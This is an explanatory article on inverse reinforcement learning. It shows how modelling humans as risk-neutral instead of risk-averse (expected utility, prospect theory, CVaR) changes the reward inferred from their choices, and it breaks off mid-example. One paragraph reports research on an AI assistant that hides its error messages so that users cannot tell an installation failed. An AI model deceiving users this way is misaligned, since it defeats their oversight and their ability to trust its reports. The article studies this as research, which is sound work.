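# Modelling humans as risk-averse when learning from their behaviour: how the choice of decision model changes the inferred objective

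## What must a machine assume about people before it can learn from their choices?

Engineers often cannot fully specify what they want a machine to do. Driving well, for instance, means trading off speed, comfort, courtesy and much else, and nobody has a complete list of these factors with the right weights. Engineers can instead have the machine infer the aim from what people do.

Behaviour depends on how people decide as well as on what they want. Someone who turns down a gamble may not care for the prize, or may want it but dislike the risk. The choice looks the same either way, so a machine that learns from it needs an assumption about how the person makes decisions. Most methods assume that people judge a gamble by its average result. Psychologists and economists have known for decades that people often do not, and when the assumption is wrong, the machine attributes the resulting difference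 in behaviour to what people want.

### The parts of a decision problem

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. For a commuter travelling to work by train, the *state* is her situation at any moment, such as being on the platform, at the junction or at work. An *action* is something she can do in that state, such as boarding the direct train or a train that requires a change. The direct train always takes 40 minutes. The other route takes 30 minutes if she makes her connection and 70 if she misses it, which happens one time in ten.

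A *policy* is a rule that fixes, for each state, which action she takes or with what probability she takes it. A *reward function* gives a number to each state or action and stands for what she wants. If she cares only about time, it might be −1 for every minute of travel. The *return* is the total reward over the whole trip, so −40 for the direct train and either −30 or −70 for the route with a change. (Researchers usually shrink later rewards by a discount factor, which a short train ride can do without.)

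Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from the reward function and looks for the policy with the highest expected return, the probability-weighted average of possible returns. The route with a change has an expected return of 0.9 × (−30) + 0.1 × (−70) = −34. This is higher than the −40 for the route without a change, so a program with this reward function would change trains.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead starts from the policy, or from a sample of the person's actions, and looks for the reward function behind them. This requires a *decision model*, the assumed rule that turns a person's objective into choices, which Skalse and Abate (2024) call a behavioural model in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. For each candidate reward function, the learner uses the decision model to compute how probable the person's actual choices would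 have been. It then keeps the candidate that makes those choices most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. A Bayesian version also weighs each candidate by how plausible it was beforehand, and gives a probability for every reward function instead of selecting one.

### The Boltzmann model

The simplest decision model has people always take the best action. It breaks down as soon as someone makes a mistake, so most methods allow for noise. The usual choice is the *Boltzmann model*, in which the probability of an action grows exponentially with its expected return:

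$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q^*(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q^*(s,a'))}$$

Here $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. The number β sets how strongly the person responds to differences in return. At β = 0 she picks at random, and as β grows she gets closer to always picking the best option. Some authors call β the rationality parameter. In physics the temperature would be 1/β, so a higher temperature would mean more random choices, but Skalse and Abate, like some others, call β itself the temperature.

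Suppose the commuter takes the direct train nine mornings in ten. If she cares only about time and β is 0.2, the model gives the direct train a probability of only 23%. No other value of β fits her choices either, because the model never gives the option with the lower expected return more than half the probability. The learner therefore has to change the reward function, for example by adding a bonus of *b* minutes for riding the direct train, which might stand for a better seat or a quieter ride. The best fit to nine mornings in ten satisfies β(*b* − 6) = ln 9, so the bonus is 17 minutes at β = 0.2 and 8.2 minutes at β = 1.

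So the same ten mornings can imply a strong or a mild preference for the direct train, depending on β, which the learner usually fixes in advance. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains that the learner cannot recover β from choices unless it already knows some reward to calibrate against. Doubling every reward and halving β leaves each choice probability unchanged.

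Researchers have offered several defences of the Boltzmann model. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) derive it for a person who settles for "good enough", as the most random way of choosing that falls short of the best reward by a given average amount. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists other defences, including one from thermodynamics in which finding the best option takes energy. It also notes that economists have a rival account of noisy choice, random-utility models, in which people maximise a utility that fluctuates. These defences concern how noisily people choose and do not justify putting *expected* return in the exponent.

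Even so, the model remains widely used. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes it as the most popular stochastic model in reward inference, and *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) still treats it as the standard account of human decisions.

### Learning from comparisons

Some tasks, such as steering a simulated robot through a backflip, are hard for most people to demonstrate but easy to judge. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of one- to two-second clips and asked which they preferred. About an hour of answers was enough to train the robot to do a backflip.

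To turn answers into rewards they used the *Bradley-Terry model*, which statisticians devised in 1952 for paired comparisons. Each item *i* has a positive strength $p_i$, and a judge prefers *i* to *j* with probability $p_i/(p_i + p_j)$. An item of strength 3 beats an item of strength 1 three times in four. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the step to the modern form: write each strength as the exponential of a score, $p_i = e^{r_i}$, and the probability depends only on the difference between the scores. With β included,

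$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-\beta\,(r_i - r_j))}$$

Chess ratings work in a similar way, since the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. A clip's score is the sum of the rewards along it, and the learner again adjusts the reward function until the recorded answers are as probable as possible. Most users of the model set β to 1, so the scale of the rewards determines how strongly a gap in scores affects the predicted choice. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, because people make mistakes even when the better clip is obvious, so the predicted probability of choosing either clip never rises above 95%, however large the gap.

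The Bradley-Terry model resembles the Boltzmann model because the Boltzmann formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry formula when there are only two options. Jeon and colleagues show that many kinds of human feedback, though not all, can be treated as a choice from a set of options. A comparison is a choice between two options, while a demonstration is a choice from all the trajectories, or sequences of states and actions, that the person could have produced. The Bradley-Terry model is also the usual basis for training language models on human preferences, so what is true of the Boltzmann model also applies to much of current practice.

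### Where risk neutrality comes in

Neither formula has a term for risk. Both assume that people are *risk-neutral*, meaning that they judge a gamble only by its expected value. In the Boltzmann model, this assumption comes from $Q^*$, which is an average over everything that might happen next. In the general formula of Jeon and colleagues, the exponent contains β times the *expected* reward when an option leads to several possible trajectories. The commuter's route with a change therefore enters only as −34. A train that took exactly 34 minutes every day would get the same score, so the model treats her as indifferent between the two.

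Attitudes to risk affect comparisons less directly, because a rater who watches two whole clips is comparing things that have already happened, with no gamble left to judge. The usual model scores each clip by its outcome, including any luck. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) object that this can favour a bad decision that happened to turn out well, such as buying a lottery ticket that wins. They propose scoring each clip by its regret, the amount of expected return lost through the decisions in it, so that buying the ticket counts as a mistake even when it wins. The regret model predicted people's preferences better than the usual one, but the test task involved no chance, so the result doesn't show how well the model handles risk. Because regret is a difference between two expected values, a cautious person's refusal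 of a favourable bet would also count as a mistake.

Expected value can also be used to model a rater who cannot see everything. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) consider a software assistant that can hide its error messages, so a user who sees no error has to guess whether the installation failed. The researchers model the user's preference with the same formula as before, using the return averaged over what the user believes may have happened. They grant that the Boltzmann assumption is false in practice, but defend it as an optimistic simplification because real raters should cause problems at least as bad.

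After fitting the reward function, engineers normally train a policy to maximise its expected value. The machine will then accept gambles on the person's behalf based on their average reward, even if the clips never contained a gamble.

Maximum entropy IRL, a well-known method, unintentionally models people as risk-seeking when outcomes depend on chance, though most people are risk-averse. It assigns probabilities to whole trajectories and picks the most random distribution that fits the data. Gleave and Toyer (2022) explain in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this happens because the method counts the randomness of the world along with the randomness of the person. The usual version weights each trajectory by its probability times the exponential of its return. For the commuter at β = 0.2, this scores the route with a change at about −30.5, close to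 its lucky outcome, although the true average is −34. Maximum causal entropy IRL corrects this by counting only the randomness in her own actions, given what she knows when she acts. It models her as maximising expected return plus a bonus for varying her actions, which restores the average.

Researchers thus usually assume that people are risk-neutral, though they seldom say so. In *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (2017), Singh, Lacotte and colleagues called this the prevalent modelling assumption in IRL, and Skalse and Abate said the same in 2024.

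### Imitating a person and learning what she values

How much this matters depends on what the learned reward is for. One use is imitation, where the reward function is a means of getting the machine to do what the person does. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that their algorithm performs nearly as well as the expert, as measured by the expert's own reward function, even though it may never recover that function. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as minutes travelled and number of changes. Expected return is then the same weighted sum of the features' averages, so a policy that matches the expert's averages earns the same expected return whatever the weights are.

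This guarantee also assumes risk neutrality. If minutes are the only feature, a service that takes 30 minutes four days in five and 80 minutes on the fifth averages 40, so it counts as a perfect match for the direct train. The commuter might not consider the two equal. Still, a machine that copies the choices she makes on the line she already uses will mostly serve her well, however wrong it is about her reasons.

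The other use is to find out what she values, in order to act for her in situations where nobody has watched her choose. For this use, the machine's account of her reasons matters. Say she has no fondness for the direct train but dreads the 70-minute journey. If the railway began to hold the connecting train, so that the faster route always took 30 minutes, she would switch at once. A machine that has learned a 17-minute bonus for the direct train would score it at −23 and the faster route at −30. It would keep booking the direct train, adding ten minutes to her journey each day. Had it assumed β = 1 and learned a bonus of 8.2, it would have booked the right train, while still wrongly assuming that she likes the direct one.

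### Misspecification

The machine in this example calculates correctly, but the decision model it assumes differs from the one that produced the behaviour. More mornings of data would only make it more confident in the bonus. This difference between the assumed and actual decision models is called *misspecification*. It is distinct from ambiguity, where several reward functions fit the behaviour equally well even under the correct decision model.

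Early work on inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) was concerned with ambiguity, because different reward functions can explain the same behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, first formally defined IRL as the problem of extracting a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior". They had two uses in mind, acquiring a skill from an expert and finding out what a natural system is optimising. They worked out the full set of reward functions under which a given policy is optimal, but they assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal. Later researchers relaxed this assumption with the Boltzmann model and its relatives, which allow mistakes only if they are random.

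People often depart from optimal behaviour in systematic ways, and Steinhardt and Evans explain why this is dangerous in a 2017 essay on misspecified models in inverse reinforcement learning. Machine learning is good at predicting what can be checked against data, but nobody observes a person's values directly, so an inferred reward function can be checked only against the behaviour it predicts. A learner can also be wrong about what a person knows. If someone walks to a café without knowing it has closed, a learner that assumes full knowledge will infer that the person wanted a walk.

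Their worked example concerns Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and does it on the last one. They ran IRL on her choices with two decision models. The first assumed she was optimal apart from random noise, and the second also allowed for the possibility that she was a hyperbolic discounter, a person who gives undue weight to the immediate present and so keeps putting things off. After six days of waiting, the first model gave a very high probability that Alice did not care about the task. When she finally did it, the first model attributed all her choices to a high level of noise, and its estimate of how much she cared returned to roughly its starting value. The second model never gave a high probability that she did not care. The noise term did not protect the first model from a systematic bias, because it treated the evidence of that bias as random error.

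A model can predict a person's choices accurately and still be wrong about what they value. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on boring work to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring work predicts 99% of the days correctly. A model with the right goal and a small error elsewhere can easily predict fewer days correctly, and a learner that selects the more accurate model will then infer the wrong values.

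Researchers disagree about how far better decision models can fix this. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with a wrong model of the human may infer a worse reward function than a designer could have written by hand. Skalse and Abate think it will never be realistic to remove misspecification altogether, because that would require a full account of how preferences produce behaviour, which would settle many of the main questions of psychology and cognitive science. Steinhardt and Evans wrote about false beliefs, forgetting and procrastination, but not attitudes to risk, which Singh and colleagues took up in the same year. Singh and colleagues were concerned with robots that share a road or a workspace with people. A robot that assumes a cautious driver is risk-neutral will misjudge what that driver does next, in situations where a collision is possible.

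## What are the main models of how people choose under risk?

The Boltzmann model can account for caution if its exponent uses a score other than expected return. Let $V(a)$ be the score a person gives to an uncertain option $a$. The probability that she picks $a$ still grows with $\exp(\beta V(a))$, so β still accounts for her mistakes, while the rule for computing $V$ accounts for her attitude to risk. Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020) made this change in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, for robots that work beside people.

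In one example, a person chooses between a sure 100 dollars and a gamble with an 80% chance of 130 dollars and a 20% chance of nothing. People tend to take the sure money. The models below give different values for the gamble's *certainty equivalent*, the sure amount that the person would find as good as the gamble. If that amount is below 100 dollars, she turns the gamble down.

### Expected value

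For outcomes $x_i$ with probabilities $p_i$, the risk-neutral score is

$$V = \sum_i p_i\, x_i$$

The gamble's expected value is 0.8 × $130 = $104, so a risk-neutral person takes it. The expected value model uses the dollar amounts and probabilities without adjustment, so it cannot represent risk aversion. Expected value is also the benchmark for the other models. A person is risk-averse about a gamble if her certainty equivalent is below its expected value, and risk-seeking if it is above.

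### Expected utility

*Expected utility* replaces each amount with its utility, a number for how good that amount is to the person:

$$V = \sum_i p_i\, u(x_i)$$

A risk-averse person has a *concave* utility function, so each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. If $u(x) = \sqrt{x}$, the sure 100 dollars has a utility of 10 and the gamble has an expected utility of 0.8 × √130 = 9.12, so she takes the sure money. Squaring 9.12 gives the gamble's certainty equivalent, about 83 dollars. Her caution comes entirely from how she values the outcomes, because the calculation still uses the actual probabilities.

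The square root belongs to the power family, $u(x) = x^k$ with $k$ between 0 and 1. The other common family is exponential, $u(x) = 1 - e^{-cx}$. With $c$ = 0.01 per dollar, the gamble is worth 87 dollars to her. The two families differ more once she has savings. Suppose she owns 1,000 dollars and judges outcomes by her total wealth. Under the exponential form, the gamble is still worth 87 dollars, because her aversion to a given gamble is the same at every level of wealth. Under the square root, it is now worth 103 dollars, and she accepts. Singh and colleagues note that the exponential form has long been popular for describing attitudes to risk. They also cite a theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin, which shows that slight caution over moderate stakes implies absurd caution over large ones.

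Expected utility is also useful for learning what people want, because with it, choices between gambles show how much better one outcome is than another. Choices between certain outcomes show only their order. If the commuter prefers a 30-minute journey to a 40-minute one, and that to a 70-minute one, utilities of 1, 0.9 and 0 fit her choices as well as 1, 0.1 and 0. But suppose she can choose between a certain 40-minute journey and a train that takes either 30 or 70 minutes, and has no preference when the chance of the long journey is 5%. With the utility of 30 minutes set at 1 and that of 70 at 0, the train's expected utility is 0.95, so 40 minutes must also have a utility of 0.95. Lengthening the journey from 30 to 40 minutes therefore matters to her one-twentieth as much as lengthening it from 30 to 70. If every minute mattered equally, she would have accepted up to a 25% chance of the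 long journey. The zero and unit of the scale are arbitrary, as with temperature, but the ratios between differences in utility are not.

This measurement relies on people weighting outcomes by their stated probabilities, and they often do not. The economist Maurice Allais showed in 1953 that raising a probability from 99% to 100% affects people's choices more than raising it from 10% to 11%. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, offered 156 money managers a related pair of choices between bets on the Dow Jones index, and 53% made a combination of choices that no utility function allows.

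### Cumulative prospect theory

Tversky and Kahneman's model, *cumulative prospect theory* (CPT), describes how people choose without claiming they should choose that way. It transforms both the outcomes and the probabilities.

People in this model judge outcomes as gains or losses from a *reference point*, often their present position, rather than as totals of wealth. A *value function* then takes the place of utility:

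$$v(x) = \begin{cases} x^{0.88} & \text{if } x \ge 0 \\ -2.25\,(-x)^{0.88} & \text{if } x < 0 \end{cases}$$

The factor 2.25 expresses *loss aversion*, meaning that losing 100 dollars counts 2.25 times as much as gaining 100. The exponent 0.88 expresses *diminishing sensitivity*, meaning that a change matters less the further it lies from the reference point. *Probabilistic Risk Sensitivity and Loss Aversion in Cumulative Prospect Theory* (2026) distinguishes the two because loss aversion compares losses with gains, while diminishing sensitivity describes the curvature within each. Loss aversion makes people refuse bets they might lose, whereas diminishing sensitivity makes them more willing to gamble when every option is a loss.

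*Probability weighting* changes the probabilities. For gains,

$$w^+(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\left(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}}, \qquad \gamma = 0.61$$

and for losses $w^-$ has the same form with 0.69 in place of 0.61. A 5% chance of a gain counts as 13%, a 50% chance as 42% and an 80% chance as 61%. The gamble on 130 dollars therefore scores 0.61 × 130^0.88 = 44, against 57.5 for the sure 100, and its certainty equivalent is 74 dollars. Almost all the caution here sits in the probabilities. With the true 80% in place of the weight, the value function alone would put the gamble at 101 dollars and she would take it.

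Gambles with many outcomes need one more step. In the 1979 version of prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky weighted each probability separately. Take a lottery with ten equally likely prizes, all between 90 and 99 dollars. Each 10% chance would count as 19%, the weights would add up to almost 1.9, and the lottery would beat a sure 100 dollars even though every prize is smaller. The 1979 theory needed a preliminary stage in which people discard such obviously inferior options. CPT avoids the problem by ranking the outcomes and weighting cumulative probabilities. With gains numbered from smallest to largest, the weight on gain $i$ is

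$$\pi_i^+ = w^+(p_i + \dots + p_n) - w^+(p_{i+1} + \dots + p_n)$$

The weight $\pi_i$ on a gain $x_i$ is the weighted chance of doing at least that well minus the weighted chance of doing better. For a loss, it is the weighted chance of doing at least that badly minus the weighted chance of doing worse. The score $V$ is the sum of $\pi_i\, v(x_i)$ over all outcomes.

Tversky and Kahneman illustrate the rule with a die. A player wins the number of dollars rolled if it is even and loses that number if it is odd. Each face has a probability of 0.17, but their estimates give weights of 0.24, 0.10 and 0.08 to winning 6, 4 and 2 dollars, and 0.23, 0.12 and 0.10 to losing 5, 3 and 1. Only the largest win and the largest loss get more weight than their probability. The game is worth 50 cents on average, but its CPT score is −1.44, so the model predicts that the player will refuse. Without loss aversion,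 the score would be +0.27 and she would play. The refusal therefore depends on how the model values outcomes, whereas the caution in the gamble on 130 dollars came from how it weights probabilities.

The four numbers (0.88, 2.25, 0.61 and 0.69) are medians from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who chose between gambles and series of sure amounts over three one-hour sessions. Researchers still use them, and *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026) gives them as typical values. The estimates reflect a pattern in the students' median certainty equivalents for gambles on 100 dollars.

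| Gamble | Expected value (dollars) | Median certainty equivalent (dollars) | Attitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of winning 100 | 5 | 14 | Risk-seeking |
| 95% chance of winning 100 | 95 | 78 | Risk-averse |
| 5% chance of losing 100 | −5 | −8 | Risk-averse |
| 95% chance of losing 100 | −95 | −84 | Risk-seeking |

Of the 25 students, 22 showed this whole *fourfold pattern*, with some variation from choice to choice. Tversky and Kahneman also found no general trait of risk aversion, since a student's caution about likely gains hardly predicted her caution about unlikely losses. A learner that describes a person's attitude to risk with one number, fitted to one kind of gamble, may therefore mispredict her choices in the other kinds.

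### When the probabilities are unknown

The people in these examples know the odds, but drivers and patients seldom do. Decision theorists speak of *risk* when the probabilities are known and of *ambiguity* when they are not. Singh and colleagues illustrate the difference with two urns that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. Urn 1 holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and urn 2 holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Most people choose to draw from urn 1 when a red ball pays 10 dollars, and they still do when a black ball pays instead.

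Expected utility cannot explain both choices. Suppose a person believes that a fraction $q$ of the balls in urn 2 are red. Choosing urn 1 when red pays implies that $q$ is below one half, and choosing it when black pays implies that $q$ is above one half. The utility of 10 dollars cancels out of both comparisons, so changing the utility function cannot remove the contradiction.

CPT can describe these choices because, when the odds are unknown, it attaches weights directly to events. Red from urn 2 and black from urn 2 can each get a lower weight than either colour from urn 1. CPT can also describe a preference for unknown odds. Tversky and Kahneman report that people often prefer a bet on a subject they know well to a matched bet on chance, even though the odds of the chance bet are clear.

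### Coherent risk measures

Singh and colleagues chose another approach for their work on drivers. A *risk measure* ρ turns an uncertain cost $Z$ into a single number, and expected cost is one example. A *coherent* risk measure obeys four axioms, which mathematicians working on finance proposed in 1999:

- Monotonicity: if $Z \le Z'$ whatever happens, then $\rho(Z) \le \rho(Z')$. An option that never costs more cannot count as riskier.
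- Translation invariance: $\rho(Z + a) = \rho(Z) + a$. A sure extra cost of ten minutes adds exactly ten.
- Positive homogeneity: $\rho(\lambda Z) = \lambda \rho(Z)$ for $\lambda \ge 0$. Doubling every cost doubles the score.
- Subadditivity: $\rho(Z + Z') \le \rho(Z) + \rho(Z')$. Combining two risks never makes them worse than the two taken separately, so spreading one's bets can help.

When there are finitely many outcomes, a theorem gives every such measure the same form:

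$$\rho(Z) = \max_{q \in \mathcal{Q}} \; \mathbb{E}_q[Z]$$

The *risk envelope* $\mathcal{Q}$ is a set of probability distributions, and the person judges each option by its highest expected cost under any distribution in the set. The measure equals the ordinary expected cost if the envelope contains only the true distribution, and the worst possible cost if it contains every distribution. The model represents risk aversion only by adjusting the probabilities, and leaves the costs unchanged.

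The same idea applies to Ellsberg's urns. If a person thinks urn 2 could contain anything from 30 to 70 red balls, her worst-case expected prize from it is 3 dollars, whichever colour wins, while her expected prize from urn 1 is 5 dollars. A coherent risk measure can therefore describe aversion to both risk and ambiguity, which makes it suitable for modelling driving, where nobody knows the exact odds of a collision.

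The best-known example is *conditional value-at-risk* (CVaR), the average cost in the worst fraction α of cases. For continuous costs,

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,Z \mid Z \ge v_{1-\alpha}(Z)\,\right]$$

where $v_{1-\alpha}$ is the cost that $Z$ stays at or below with probability 1 − α. At α = 0.2, the commuter judges the route with a change by its worst 20 mornings in 100. She misses her connection on ten of them, which take 70 minutes, and the other ten take 30, so the route scores 50 and she prefers the direct train at 40. At α = 1 the score is the ordinary average of 34. The two routes tie at α = 0.4.

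The risk envelope for CVaR contains every distribution that makes no outcome more than 1/α times as likely as it really is. At α = 0.5, the chance of winning nothing in the gamble on 130 dollars can double to 40%, so the certainty equivalent is 0.6 × 130 = 78 dollars. It was 83 dollars under the square-root utility and 74 under CPT, so all three models predict that she will refuse.

The models differ more on other gambles. CVaR never values an option above its expected value, so it cannot explain why people buy lottery tickets or gamble to escape a probable loss. It reproduces only the two risk-averse rows of the fourfold pattern.

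Tversky and Kahneman's data can also be used to test two of the axioms. Positive homogeneity holds roughly: for an even chance of winning 50, 100 or 200 dollars, the students' certainty equivalents were 21, 36 and 76 dollars, or about 40% of the prize each time. Translation invariance fails near the reference point. The students found an even chance of losing 20 or winning 50 dollars as attractive as an even chance of losing 50 or winning 112. If translation invariance held, adding 70 dollars to every amount would preserve the match, so an even chance of winning 50 or 120 would be as attractive as an even chance of winning 20 or 182. The students required only 149 instead of 182, because the gambles no longer included losses. Singh and colleagues defend coherent measures mainly by citing their axioms, their range from risk-neutral to worst-case, and how easy they are to compute with.

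### How well the models describe people

Kahneman and Tversky based the original 1979 version of prospect theory on short questions with at most 141 respondents each. Ruggeri, Alí and colleagues (2020), in *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, asked 4,098 people in 19 countries 17 of the 20 questions. The results replicated for 94% of the questions. The theory rests on 13 contrasts between questions, and 12 of those also replicated, but 77% of the effects were smaller than in 1979. The study confirms that people depart from expected utility in the ways the theory describes, but it did not test the later formulas or the four estimates.

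Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, tested the formulas on 9,831 pairs of gambles, more than thirty times as many as any earlier data set. They used neural networks to find the best utility and weighting functions that each theory allows, so that a badly chosen curve would not put any theory at a disadvantage. Expected utility correctly predicted which gamble most people preferred in 81.4% of the pairs, and prospect theory did so in 82.3%. Probability weighting added less than one percentage point of accuracy, and the fitted weighting functions showed much less overweighting of small probabilities than earlier studies had found.

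This may be partly because many of the pairs were easy. *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (2025) trained a language model to predict choices from the same data. The model's written reasoning used expected value in 6,495 problems and prospect theory in 113. The task may also have favoured expected value. *SimBench* (2025), a test of how well language models simulate people, reproduces the question that the 14,711 online workers saw. It asked them to aim for the most dollars and promised a bonus of 10% of the result, or nothing if the result was negative. A loss therefore cost them no money, so the data are a weak test of loss aversion. Online workers also chose more randomly than people in laboratories, with choices closer to an even split even when one gamble was clearly better.

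Peterson and colleagues got their largest improvement by dropping an assumption that all four models share, that a person scores each gamble without regard to the alternative. A network that evaluated both gambles together reached 84.8%. A simpler model reached 84.2% by switching between two utility functions, only one of which showed loss aversion, and two weighting functions, depending on the pair. *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (2026) ran an automated search for formulas on 8,931 of the problems and found a similar result. The search rediscovered expected utility and prospect theory, but the best formula scored each gamble by its advantage over the other. If a gamble's score depends on the alternative, a learner has no fixed $V(a)$ to put into the Boltzmann model.

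Another rival, BEAST (Best Estimate and Sampling Tools), combines expected value with sensitivity to the chance of regretting the choice. In *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning*, Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2019) compared it with CPT on 48 new problems. BEAST's predictions of the share of people who would choose each gamble had a typical error of 10 percentage points, against 14 for a version of CPT with random noise, but the researchers had fitted BEAST to more data. In the final version, *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning*, Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2025) fed BEAST's predictions into a machine-learning system. The system predicted choices better than neural networks trained on extensive data and better than dozens of behavioural models.

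These contests mostly test predictions of a crowd's average choices, but a machine learning one person's values has to predict that person's choices. CPT does better at predicting individuals. In a comparison of 58 published models on this task, a variant of CPT came first both for gains and for gambles that mix gains and losses. Evidence from outside the laboratory also supports CPT. In *Prospect Theory in the Field*, Han, Sui and Yang (2023) estimated its parameters from the money flowing into and out of mutual funds, and their estimates agree well with those from experiments.

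The evidence for individual parts of CPT is weaker. Bernheim and Sprenger (2019), in *Direct Tests of Cumulative Prospect Theory*, changed the rank of a payoff and measured whether its weight changed. The estimated changes ranged from −3% to +3%, so they found no evidence for the rank dependence that separates CPT from the 1979 theory. Peterson and colleagues likewise found that CPT predicted slightly worse than the 1979 theory once they had enough data. Lejarraga and Hertwig (2021), in *Three Theories of Choice and Their Psychology of Losses*, argue that evidence has accumulated against loss aversion as a fundamental regularity. The reversal between gains and losses may also depend on risk. Chung, Glimcher and Tymula (2019), in *An Experimental Comparison of Risky and Riskless Choice*, found it when people chose between lotteries, but not when the same people chose between sure things.

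Researchers also disagree about whether these departures from expected value reflect attitudes to risk. In 2024 the economist Ryan Oprea asked people to value lotteries, such as a 10% chance of 25 dollars, and riskless "mirrors" of them, such as 10% of 25 dollars for sure. People showed the fourfold pattern and loss aversion for both, which suggested that they were struggling with the arithmetic rather than reacting to risk. A re-analysis, *Decisions under risk are decisions under complexity comment*, traces this result to the 75% of participants who made errors on the comprehension questions. The other 25% mostly valued the mirrors at their expected value and the lotteries as prospect theory predicts.

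## How can one choice imply different objectives?

Expected utility, CPT and CVaR all predict that a person will refuse the gamble on 130 dollars, but for different reasons. A learner that infers what she wants from her choice will therefore reach different conclusions depending on which model it assumes.

Suppose a driver can get to work by a main road that always takes 30 minutes, or by a back road that takes 20. On 1% of trips along the back road she has a minor crash, which she dislikes as much as *c* extra minutes of driving, counting everything from the repair bill to the fright. She finds the two roads equally good. The learner knows the times and the odds, and has to work out *c*. Under the Boltzmann model the driver would take each road half the time whatever the value of β, so random error does not affect the answer.

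### Four answers from one choice

If the learner assumes that she minimises expected cost, the average cost of the back road must equal 30 minutes:

$$0.99 \times 20 + 0.01 \times (20 + c) = 30$$

The left side simplifies to 20 + 0.01*c*, so *c* is 1,000 minutes.

Under expected utility, the learner also needs a function for how bad a trip of *z* minutes is. With the exponential form, turned round to apply to costs, this disutility is $e^{0.01z}$, and each extra minute hurts about 1% more than the one before. Her indifference now means that

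$$0.99\,e^{0.2} + 0.01\,e^{0.2 + 0.01c} = e^{0.3}$$

Dividing by $e^{0.2}$ gives $0.99 + 0.01\,e^{0.01c} = e^{0.1} = 1.105$. So $e^{0.01c}$ is 11.52, and *c* is 100 × ln 11.52, or about 244 minutes.

For CPT, suppose her reference point is the 20 minutes of a trouble-free trip on the back road, and her value function is a straight line on each side of it. The main road is then a certain loss of 10 minutes, and the back road is a 1% chance of losing *c*. Loss aversion multiplies both losses by the same factor and cancels out. The weighting function for losses gives

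$$w^-(0.01) = \frac{0.01^{0.69}}{\left(0.01^{0.69} + 0.99^{0.69}\right)^{1/0.69}} = \frac{0.0417}{1.051} = 0.0397$$

She treats the 1% chance as almost 4%. Setting 0.0397*c* equal to 10 gives a crash cost of about 252 minutes.

Under CVaR with α = 0.1, she judges the back road by its worst ten trips in a hundred. One of these includes a crash and the other nine take 20 minutes each, so on average they count as 20 + *c*/10 minutes. This equals 30 minutes when *c* is 100.

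The same indifference therefore implies that she considers a crash as bad as losing 1,000, 244, 252 or 100 minutes. In three of the calculations, her choice fixes only the product of this loss and the weight she puts on a crash. That product must equal the ten minutes she saves, as 0.01 × 1,000, 0.0397 × 252 and 0.1 × 100 all do. The exponential model keeps the true probability but makes long trips count for more. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) describes a similar problem in decision theory. If both a person's utilities and her beliefs are subjective, a high value may mean that she thinks an outcome is likely or that she cares about it a lot.

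The settings within a model can affect the inferred crash cost as much as the choice of model. CVaR gives a cost of 1,000 × α minutes for any α from 0.01 to 1, so its estimate can be anywhere from 10 to 1,000 minutes. Changing the exponential model's rate from 0.01 to 0.02 lowers its estimate to 157 minutes. In CPT, replacing the straight-line value function with Tversky and Kahneman's curved one raises the estimate from 252 to 391 minutes. Keeping the straight line but moving the reference point to the main road's 30 minutes lowers the estimate to 112 minutes, because the back road then offers a likely gain of ten minutes and a small chance of a loss, so loss aversion no longer cancels out.

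Economists have applied the expected-value calculation to real roads. In 1987 the US government allowed states to raise the speed limit on rural interstates from 55 to 65 miles per hour. Ashenfelter and Greenstone (2002), in *Using Mandated Speed Limits to Measure the Value of a Statistical Life*, estimated that fatality rates rose by roughly 35%. In the 21 states they studied, the higher limit saved about 125,000 hours of travel for each life lost. At the average hourly wage, this time is worth 1.54 million dollars per death. They treat this figure as an upper limit on the value of a life, because the states chose to make the trade and might have accepted less time saved per death. In the same way, if the driver preferred the back road instead of being indifferent, an expected-value learner would know only that she considers a crash less bad than losing 1,000 minutes. The upper limit for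 the states depends on how they weighed the risk. If legislators gave each expected death twice its weight, the same decision would imply an upper limit half as high.

### What happens on a more dangerous road

All four answers reproduce the choice that the learner saw, but they lead to different decisions when the risk changes. Suppose roadworks raise the chance of a crash on the back road to 50%, and a machine has to decide how long a delay to accept by taking a safe road instead. The delay is the time the safe road takes beyond the usual 20 minutes.

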